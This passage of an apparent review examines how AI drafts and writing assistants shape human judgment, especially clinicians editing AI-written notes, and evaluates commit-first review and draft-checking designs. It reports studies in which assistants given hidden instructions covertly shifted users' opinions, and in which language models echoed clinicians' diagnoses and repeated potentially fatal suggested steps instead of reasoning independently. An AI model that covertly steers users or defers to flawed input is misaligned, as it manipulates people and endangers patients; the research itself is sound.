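Such a trial would also need to measure how long each method takes. Overseeing g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, though they found the editing mentally tiring. Doctors who have to write everything themselves may save less time or leave things out. In the PreA trial, more than a quarter of the sampled notes on patients with a report had no diagnosis to compare with the AI's. Tao and colleagues suggest using PreA's reports as templates to fill such gaps. That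 would give the specialists a draft to edit, but it would remove the separation between report and note that may have helped keep their notes independent.

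## Writing assistants that lean toward one opinion

Most of the clinical studies compare texts, so they can show that a reviewer left the draft's account in place, as the Boston oncologists tended to do. They rarely measure what the reviewer believed about the patient afterwards. Researchers who study social and political opinions have measured beliefs directly, by giving people a writing assistant that favours one side of an issue and then surveying their views.

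### An assistant with a view on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

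Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side it favoured. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so they hadn't simply let the assistant write for them.

The participants' attitudes also shifted, but less than the opinions in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, and the opinions in the posts by about 0.5. Part of that gap may exist because the survey question was a cruder measure than the labelled sentences. Still, anyone who judged the participants' beliefs from their posts would probably have overestimated how far the assistant had changed their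 minds.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% said the suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable when the suggestions matched their own view, compared with 30% when they opposed it. If clinicians are similar, they will be least likely to notice a slanted draft when it supports what they already suspect.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because they worried that people asked earlier would stick to their answers. They found that the assistant had slightly affected even these recalled opinions. Asking reviewers what they would have concluded without a draft may be unreliable for the same reason.

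### Measuring opinions weeks earlier

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those of people who wrote unaided.

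The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers measured opinions weeks before the task. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant thought its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

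About 30% of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. They were not a random group, because they chose to reject the suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the assistant had no effect on the people who accepted nothing, they should have ended up further from its position than the control group. Their shift makes it more plausible that drafts also influenced the Dutch doctors who saw them and then started from a blank page.

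The two papers share several authors, so a replication by an unconnected group would make the finding more secure.

### Accepting, writing or reading

A biased assistant might change people's minds because they accept a convenient sentence and later mistake it for their own view. Writing a position might also persuade the writer, no matter who thought of it. Or the suggestions might contain arguments the writer hadn't considered.

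Accepting text can't be the whole explanation, because people who accepted none also shifted their attitudes. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the researchers tested whether the arguments were enough by having a third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then write without the assistant. Their attitudes shifted less than those of people who received suggestions as they typed. This shows that arguments have more influence when they arrive during writing, perhaps because people encounter them repeatedly and have to respond each time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, since both groups wrote an essay. Isolating it would require a group that read the arguments and wrote nothing.

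This comparison also offers some support for the idea that doctors judge more independently when they read an AI's report before writing their own note. The parallel is loose because an ambient scribe delivers a finished note without interrupting the doctor mid-sentence.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause. People might change their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or recall one side's points more easily. The first two could also happen to clinicians who endorse a draft's account by signing it, but none of these comparisons tests that.

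Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026, *Reactive Writers*) interviewed 19 people who had just used a biased assistant, showing each a replay of the session, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers often switched from thinking of their own points to judging the assistant's. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". An Indian eye surgeon gave nearly the same reason for leaving a drafted answer unchanged. Another writer removed "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which made the claim more cautious but kept the assistant's framing.

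In the session records, the odds that people wrote about a topic in their own words were 65% higher if the assistant had suggested it. People could also have influenced the assistant's suggestions, because it continued whatever they had already typed.

Experiments with chatbots suggest that persuasion depends more on the arguments themselves than on how actively people engage with them. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that getting people to work through an issue was not much more persuasive than giving them a single generic message. In one version, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the chatbot asked reflective questions meant to help people convince themselves. In *Just the Facts* (2026), chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories much less when researchers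 told them not to use evidence or reasoned argument. If the same is true of clinical drafts, which findings the draft includes may matter more than whether the doctor edits it or writes a new note.

But people can also adopt a machine's answer when it comes with no argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgments more biased.

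### Do warnings help?

In the second of the 2026 experiments, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

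Warnings also failed in an experiment that more closely resembled reviewing a clinical draft. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political statements, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. An AI then wrote a paragraph from one of these responses, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

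Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written thought the AI-assisted writers were more extreme and more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice about such distortions before they edited. The notices did not reliably change how often writers edited or which version they preferred.

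These writers had already written down their own view and could compare the AI's paragraph with it, yet they usually approved the paragraph unchanged. Some were probably satisfied with it, since about half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better. The experiment is strong evidence that people approve text that misrepresents them in ways they dislike, but weaker evidence that their opinions changed, because the main results are about how other people saw the writers.

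Results for warnings about chatbots are more encouraging, though mixed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic questions with ChatGPT. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. It told participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and showed OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade also made it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a more general warning gave some protection. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect.

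Warnings may work better in conversation because people can easily see that someone else is making the argument, whereas a suggestion they accept becomes part of their own text. None of these experiments directly compared conversation with writing suggestions.

The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view that most academic economists hold, so the warning that produced the 28% reduction made people more resistant to information that was probably correct. A general warning about AI drafts could likewise lead doctors to discount the good ones.

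Correcting specific claims may work better than telling people that a text was biased. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. People believed the theory more when the chatbot argued for it, but later corrections reversed the effect.

### Weaker effects in everyday use

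The best evidence against a large, gradual influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some participants got a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a sixth of the shift that Jakesch and colleagues found after a few minutes of writing. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

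The difference may arise partly because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, but a drafted note always concerns the patient the doctor is about to treat. So the result is better evidence that AI doesn't slowly change doctors' general outlook than that a draft won't affect their view of one case.

Changes in opinion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to a persuasive AI fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. This fading is less reassuring in medicine, because a doctor may order a test or send a patient home within minutes of reading a draft.

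### From opinion essays to patients' notes

These experiments make it likely that a draft can change what a clinician believes, even if the clinician rewrites it. The size of that effect is much harder to estimate from them, because participants wrote about broad questions with no agreed answer and most had little reason to check the suggestions. A clinician can compare a draft with an examination, a blood test or the patient's own words, and a clear result should limit how much the draft misleads them. These checks will offer less protection when the findings are ambiguous or nobody has ordered the relevant test.

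The researchers also made their assistants much more one-sided than ordinary software. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong tilt to find out how much influence was possible. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of AI increased the number of essays that took no side by nearly 70%. A clinical system may have no fixed preference for one diagnosis, but each draft can still favour one explanation of the case.

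Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that expertise helps people recognise a false statement but may not help them notice that their view of the whole problem has shifted. In one of Requarth's examples, estate agents relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did, but were more likely to deny it. In another, a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few to be conclusive, and in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners did.

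Legal responsibility and concern for a real patient ought to make clinicians more careful. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check and edit AI text more thoroughly when more is at stake. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) offers limited support for this, since participants under different incentives reported relying on the AI to different degrees. But the doctors in the clinical studies knew their task was to produce a reply fit to send, and many still left serious errors in place.

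Lack of time probably increases the assistant's influence. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant's influence on the text was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. Participants set their own pace, so some may have finished quickly because they relied on the assistant. The assistant still influenced the slower writers, who spent far longer than many clinicians spend on a reply.

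Clinicians also review many more drafts than these participants did, so they can learn more about a system's weaknesses, but they can also stop looking for them. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began to trust the assistant and accepted suggestions without reading to the end.

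## Judging the case before seeing the draft

Warnings did little to stop biased writing assistants from shifting people's opinions. *Commit-first review* instead has the reviewer record a judgment of the case before seeing the draft. The draft can't influence that first judgment, but the reviewer can still give way to it after reading it, as people did in some experiments.

### A wrong suggestion at the outset

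*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists. Beginners rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than beginners when the suggestion was wrong, at 24.8%. The researchers simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

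These drops probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The radiologists may also have trusted the AI more because it gave ten correct suggestions in a row before it started being wrong 30% of the time.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compares how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the marks and 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study shows that wrong marks changed the inexperienced readers' judgment, but it had only about three readers at each level, too few to establish how much experience protects against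 this effect.

An early suggestion can also affect how carefully people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases. Someone who has to record an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion has a reason to search the whole image.

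### What happens at each step

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a detailed version of the procedure for accountants who consult a language model. The accountant works from the source material while the software hides the AI's output. The software shows the output only after the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence, from 0 to 100%. The paper doesn't test this protocol on accountants, and it leaves open whether recording an estimate reduces harmful reliance on the AI or makes accountants more committed to a wrong first view. *Augmentation or erosion?* also recommends that doctors form hypotheses before consulting an AI, but as a proposal, not a finding.

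The trials then handled disagreements with the AI in different ways. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists could revise their answers and flag any finding on which they wanted a colleague's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the software listed which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a critique of each, and the doctor then had to decide whether to keep or revise the original answer. Fogliato's team also suggests requiring written reasons, or a second radiologist, when a radiologist disagrees with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding.

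Asking reviewers why they changed an answer is useful too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and then reconsidered. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly among a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A record of diagnoses alone would miss these changes in confidence. They could still matter to a patient, because a doctor who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis might cancel the test that would have disproved it.

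### Does the order change accuracy?

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. In one hour, the doctors worked through up to six written cases, listing possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and next steps. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.

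The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly be from about two points in favour of answering first to about eight points against it. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

That result is weak evidence against commit-first review, which is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong. The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no wrong advice. When the AI is that accurate, doctors will tend to score higher under whichever procedure makes them follow it more closely.

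The veterinary experiment gives some evidence on that. Nineteen radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from a real AI tool. Eleven saw the tool's output alongside the image, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it. Overall accuracy was almost the same (91% and 90%). On findings where radiologists usually agree and the correct answer is most certain, those who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%).

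Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they illustrate the trade-off. Taken at face value, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right. As with the prescribing alerts, we can calculate the break-even point: answering first would improve overall accuracy only if more than a third of outputs were wrong, and this tool was wrong on about 6% of all findings. But overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and a hospital might accept several trivial errors to avoid one dangerous one.

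The tool's red flags provide better evidence that early advice anchored the readers. The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray, so a sudden jump in how often readers reported them is probably due to the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points among readers who saw the flags from the start and 11 among those who answered before seeing them. The second group hardly changed any answers after seeing the flags, so most of its 11 points must come from real differences between the findings. Subtracting 11 from 24 gives a rough estimate of about 13 points for the flag's influence on the first group.

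This influence was mostly on less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, readers reported it at nearly the same rate in both groups (67% and 65%). They may already have been checking those findings carefully.

### Do people stand by their first answer?

The veterinary radiologists rarely changed the answers they had recorded before seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of 10,560, or 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They stayed independent but gained little from a tool that was more accurate than they were. When they had reported something the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion less often than readers who had seen the AI's answers from the start (6% against 11%). Recording an answer first may have made them less open to doubt from any source.

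An experiment with the general public found much less resistance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate from pictures of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are prompts or delays meant to make people think before they accept advice. Some participants answered first and could then update their answer, some had to click to see the advice, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

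When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they immediately saw its suggestion and explanation, 27% with the forcing functions, and 49% with no AI. The forcing functions reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy that the wrong advice caused. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, they made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%).

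The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over a delay. Many people also seem to have abandoned correct answers. If those who answered first began about as accurate as the participants with no AI, they must have abandoned nearly half of their correct first answers after seeing the wrong suggestion.

Doctors who diagnose first can also end up closer to the AI than doctors who have it from the start. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult hormone-related cases and an AI called PULSE. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case and then reconsidered it with PULSE's answer. Another three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answer while they worked. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but cases where only the doctor or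 only the AI was right were less common in the diagnose-first group. They made up 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the doctor, compared with 12% to 37% in the other group.

Huang and colleagues think AI advice strongly sways doctors when it arrives late. One possible reason is that doctors gave the AI's answer their full attention because it was the only new information in the second round. The two groups also contained different doctors, and so few that individual habits could explain much of the gap. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that recording a first answer keeps the final one independent of the AI.

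Revising an initial answer often improves it. The specialists who diagnosed first corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors on cases where they and PULSE had disagreed. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who answered first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and lower in 12.

The veterinary radiologists may have been so much less likely to change their minds because they were experienced (a median of nine years) and because their tool gave only a flag and a percentage for each finding, while PULSE and the customised GPT-4 gave written reasons. A drafted note can also give written reasons for a diagnosis, so its reviewers may be more likely to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists were.

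### Why the AI must not see the reviewer's answer

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently but did not always follow them. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of a sample of 29 of these cases, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the AI had gone first. The AI was therefore repeating some doctors' diagnoses back to them, which may partly explain why answering first had no advantage.

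In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this echo directly. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first worked alone, then received the case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the reasoning came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, which the researchers could not separate from better reasoning.

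They also wrote reasoning for an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. After reading it, the models listed the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models repeated dangerous advice too. Clinicians had rated some of the imaginary clinician's suggested next steps as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The strongest models have improved since the study, but this behaviour varied so much between models that a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

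A doctor who sees the AI agree would naturally feel more confident, but agreement means little if the AI has copied the doctor's answer, just as two doctors who have conferred don't provide two independent opinions. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors ask for the AI's view before entering their own. To keep the AI's view from reaching the doctor first, the software can write and lock the draft while the reviewer records a judgment, then show the draft to the reviewer and give the judgment to the AI.

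Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. In three models tested this way, it recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to bad reasoning without reducing the benefit of good reasoning. It was less reliable at removing the most dangerous next steps. Having the clinician and the model each judge the case before either sees the other's judgment is simpler and doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to doubt.

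This separation isn't possible with an ambient scribe if the doctor has already told the patient the diagnosis, because the software rightly includes it in the draft. Agreement between the doctor's first line and the draft then shows that the scribe recorded the doctor's view correctly, but it is no evidence that the diagnosis is right. A difference would still be useful, because it could reveal that the draft had turned a tentative remark into a firm diagnosis.

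### Time, effort and formulaic answers

Answering first doesn't always take longer, but users may feel that it does.

| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Everett and colleagues: would use the tool in daily work | 96% | 95% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
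| Fogliato and colleagues: share of images on which the AI was useful | 36% | 17% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: agreement that the AI made them faster (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The 57-second difference in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure, all of them among the 43 who were supposed to answer first. Some had pasted in the case without their own answer. They did this in a paid session with a facilitator available to help, so doctors at the end of a busy clinic would probably take more shortcuts.

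Clinicians can also fill a mandatory box with words that don't commit them to any judgment, such as "chest pain" or "see note". None of these experiments measured how often that happens over months of use. Even the daily safety checklist in the Oregon intensive care notes contained copied errors. Making the box mandatory is unlikely to be enough if nobody looks at the answers.

A hospital that relies on satisfaction surveys could choose the less protective design. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people found the forcing functions more complex than immediate advice, and those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy demanding mental work also gained more from the forcing functions than other people did, at least on the full task of choosing both an ingredient and a substitute.

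Delaying access to the AI may hurt performance when time is very short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents about a local decision and write an essay justifying their choice. With ten minutes, those who could use GPT-4o only in the final third averaged 1.86, while those who could use it only in the first third averaged 3.80. With 30 minutes, the late-access group scored higher (5.77 against 4.51), although that difference was not statistically significant on its own.

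People who had 30 minutes and late access to the AI also wrote more balanced essays than people with no AI, with about as many arguments. This is some evidence that people who consult an AI late can become less committed to their first opinion, rather than ignoring the AI.

The ten-minute result probably applies best to reviewers who don't know the patient. A resident editing a summary of a stranger's hospital stay would have to read the chart before recording a judgment, and a draft is partly meant to save them that reading. A doctor who has just finished a consultation has already done most of the thinking. If a one-line answer took 15 seconds, which is a plausible guess, answering after each of 20 visits would add five minutes to the day.

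### One line before the note opens

For a visit note, a commit-first procedure could be short. The scribe prepares its draft but keeps it hidden. The doctor types a one-line assessment and the main alternative, for example "Heart failure flare-up; alternative, lung infection". The draft then opens with the doctor's line fixed beside the draft's own assessment. If the two agree, the doctor checks and edits the draft as usual. If they differ, the doctor either chooses one and briefly explains why, or orders a test or asks a colleague before deciding.

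Asking clinicians for an alternative diagnosis is worthwhile in itself, because they often don't record one. They recorded none in most of the primary care errors that Singh and colleagues studied. If the record of the woman who died of tuberculosis had listed lung disease as an alternative, the next doctor would at least have had a reason to look beyond the heart.

Before seeing a drafted reply to a patient, the doctor should write a line saying how soon the patient needs care. This can help the doctor keep a correct judgment, but it can't correct a wrong one. A doctor who read the message about the child with ketoacidosis and typed "needs to be seen now" would easily notice the conflict with a draft that called it a stomach bug. But a doctor who already thought it was a stomach bug would feel surer after reading the same diagnosis in the draft.

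One line also doesn't help doctors check most of the note. They could still miss that the draft left out the patient's weight loss or recorded an examination that never took place. Doctors could write more before opening the draft, but the more they write, the less time the draft saves.

None of the trials that tested order asked doctors to edit a drafted record. The closest evidence comes from two other studies. Most of the Seoul emergency physicians' edited notes ended up closer to the AI draft than to their own earlier versions, and Röttger and colleagues' participants usually approved the AI's paragraph. Both groups had already written far more than one line. As far as the published procedure shows, the physicians' own notes were not on the screen as they edited, and the drafts left out the main diagnosis. Neither study had a group that edited without writing first, so neither can show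 whether writing first reduced the draft's influence.

Even if it didn't, the recorded lines would be useful. A hospital could compare the doctor's first line, the draft and the signed note to see how often doctors switched to the draft's diagnosis, then use later test results to check whether they were right to switch. Edit distance can't show this. But a doctor who knows that a draft is waiting may put less thought into the first line than one who has to write the whole note, which would make the comparison less reliable.

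## Making drafts easier to check and checking the reviewers

When commit-first review is impractical and reviewers see the draft from the start, a hospital has to protect their judgment by making the draft's faults easier to find or by measuring how well reviewers find them.

### Links from each statement to its source

After their study of hospital summaries, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to the drafts, so physicians can trace each fact to the clinical note it came from. In an ambient scribe, each citation would link to the matching part of the transcript.

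Links to source passages should be most useful for catching confabulations. If a draft records a splint that nobody applied, a reviewer who follows the link will find a passage that doesn't support the statement, or no passage at all. Without the link, the reviewer would have to search the whole chart to be sure.

Links don't help with omissions, because there is no sentence to attach one to. A draft that leaves out a patient's weight loss can still have a correct link for everything it contains. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the draft against the source record instead of reading it for plausibility. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source rather than follow links from the draft.

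Links from a draft to the transcript protect only a little against framing. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes build notes, lists overstated certainty and too much emphasis on secondary concerns among scribes' typical faults. A reviewer who follows a link might notice that the draft dropped the doctor's "possibly", but no link can show that the draft put the wrong problem first. The review also describes software that records a clinician's question as a fact stated by the patient. The linked transcript would then contain the same mistake, and only the recording would reveal it.

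Links also don't help if nobody follows them. The students in the prescribing experiment could open a drug reference with one click, and many still accepted wrong alerts. A citation after every sentence might even reduce checking, if reviewers take it as a sign that the sentence is correct.

### Marking doubtful passages

Software can also highlight the statements most likely to be wrong, so that a hurried reviewer checks those first. This requires *calibration*, the subject of *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026). If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements it marks as 80% certain are right.

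In an invented example, a draft contains 40 statements, four of them wrong, and the software highlights five. If the highlights include three of the wrong statements, the reviewer can find three of the four errors by checking only those five statements. If they include only one, a reviewer who relies on them will miss the other three errors and may do worse than with no highlights.

Highlights can't mark a finding that the draft omits. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) highlighted every abnormal finding in their draft CT reports, whether or not it was correct. If a draft had missed a finding, the reader saw only unhighlighted text describing that part of the body as normal. Highlights that marked uncertainty instead would have the same weakness whenever the model was confidently wrong.

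AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* warns that visual explanations of an AI's conclusions can make its errors more convincing. It describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided, then with AI ratings, then with ratings and heatmaps of the areas behind them. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. The experiment is weak evidence on how much the heatmaps themselves contributed, because there were so few readers and they all saw the heatmaps last.

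In a survey for *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists reported more confidence when they saw the AI's full reasoning than when they saw only its labels, even when the reasoning only confirmed their own view. They also said they would be more willing to re-examine the image if an AI that showed its reasoning disagreed with them. Showing the reasoning may therefore help when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong, but make a shared mistake more dangerous by increasing the doctor's confidence in it.

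### Leaving the assessment blank

An AI scribe could draft only the history and examination and leave the assessment and plan to the doctor, who would then have no ready-made diagnosis to accept. This should do more to keep drafts from changing doctors' decisions than to help doctors catch factual errors. The best test is to compare the diagnoses of doctors randomly assigned full or partial drafts.

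A draft that leaves the diagnosis blank can still mislead through its facts, as with the Korean pre-anaesthetic drafts that physicians expected to make decisions worse. A history that omits weight loss makes tuberculosis seem less likely. Doctors would also have to write the assessment themselves, losing whatever time the software saves on it.

Radiologists already use a kind of partial draft, the structured report, which lists the items to comment on. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) used eye tracking to compare free-text reports, blank structured forms and forms that an AI had filled in. With both kinds of form, the eight readers concentrated on the parts of the chest listed on the form and found the work less mentally demanding than with free text. A blank form can therefore direct attention without supplying an answer, though it might draw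 attention away from anything it doesn't list.

Readers were faster and more accurate with the prefilled forms, which is an argument against leaving them blank. But the AI agreed closely with a panel of experts, so the comparison doesn't show how readers would perform with an AI that was often wrong. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a proof-of-concept study, explores an option between the two, in which the radiologist and the software produce the report together.

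### Listing what the draft left out

Software could help with omissions by comparing the transcript with the draft and listing what the draft left out. Omissions were the most common problem the UC Davis physicians found in their drafts. Such a list might also have helped the doctor who overlooked the ibuprofen in the case of the woman with burning stomach pain.

Deciding what to list is difficult because most of a conversation doesn't belong in a note, so a complete list would be too long to read. If the model that wrote the draft also selects the items, it may leave out the weight loss again for the same reason. A fixed rule, such as listing every symptom and medicine mentioned, would avoid this but include more irrelevant items. No list can include a question that nobody asked, such as whether the nauseous woman in the Dartmouth example could be pregnant.

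One experiment could test all four designs by planting different faults and randomly assigning reviewers to different versions of the screen. If the reasoning above is right, the results should look roughly like this.

| Planted fault | Source links | Uncertainty marks | Blank assessment | List of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented examination finding | Help | Help if the model is unsure | Little effect | No effect |
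| Symptom left out | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Helps if the symptom is listed |
| Correct facts in a misleading order | Little effect | Little effect | Helps somewhat | Little effect |
| Wrong diagnosis in the assessment | Help if the source contradicts it | Help if the model is unsure | Helps | Little effect |

The experiment would also need one group with an ordinary draft and one with no draft, and it should record diagnoses and time taken as well as corrected errors.

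### Radiologists with the image in front of them

Radiologists have the original image while they edit a report, so radiology is a demanding test of whether access to the source protects reviewers. Acosta and colleagues had one qualified radiologist and two residents report on 20 chest CT scans. For each scan, the readers edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers planted one to three errors, including false and missed findings, in half of the drafts. Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

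| | Standard template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Average number of significant errors | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Median reporting time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |

The averages work out at about 11 errors with the template and eight with the drafts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 15 of the reports started from a draft with planted errors, and the paper doesn't give the number that survived. Even if the readers had caught every one, the true failure rate could still be about one in five, because there were so few reports. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

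The experiment also compared the AI draft with a template rather than a blank page. The template described everything as normal, so for any abnormal scan it was itself a draft with errors. Radiologists routinely use such templates and are well practiced at correcting them. The experiment suggests that replacing a template with an imperfect AI draft may do no harm, but it can't show whether either one steers the reader.

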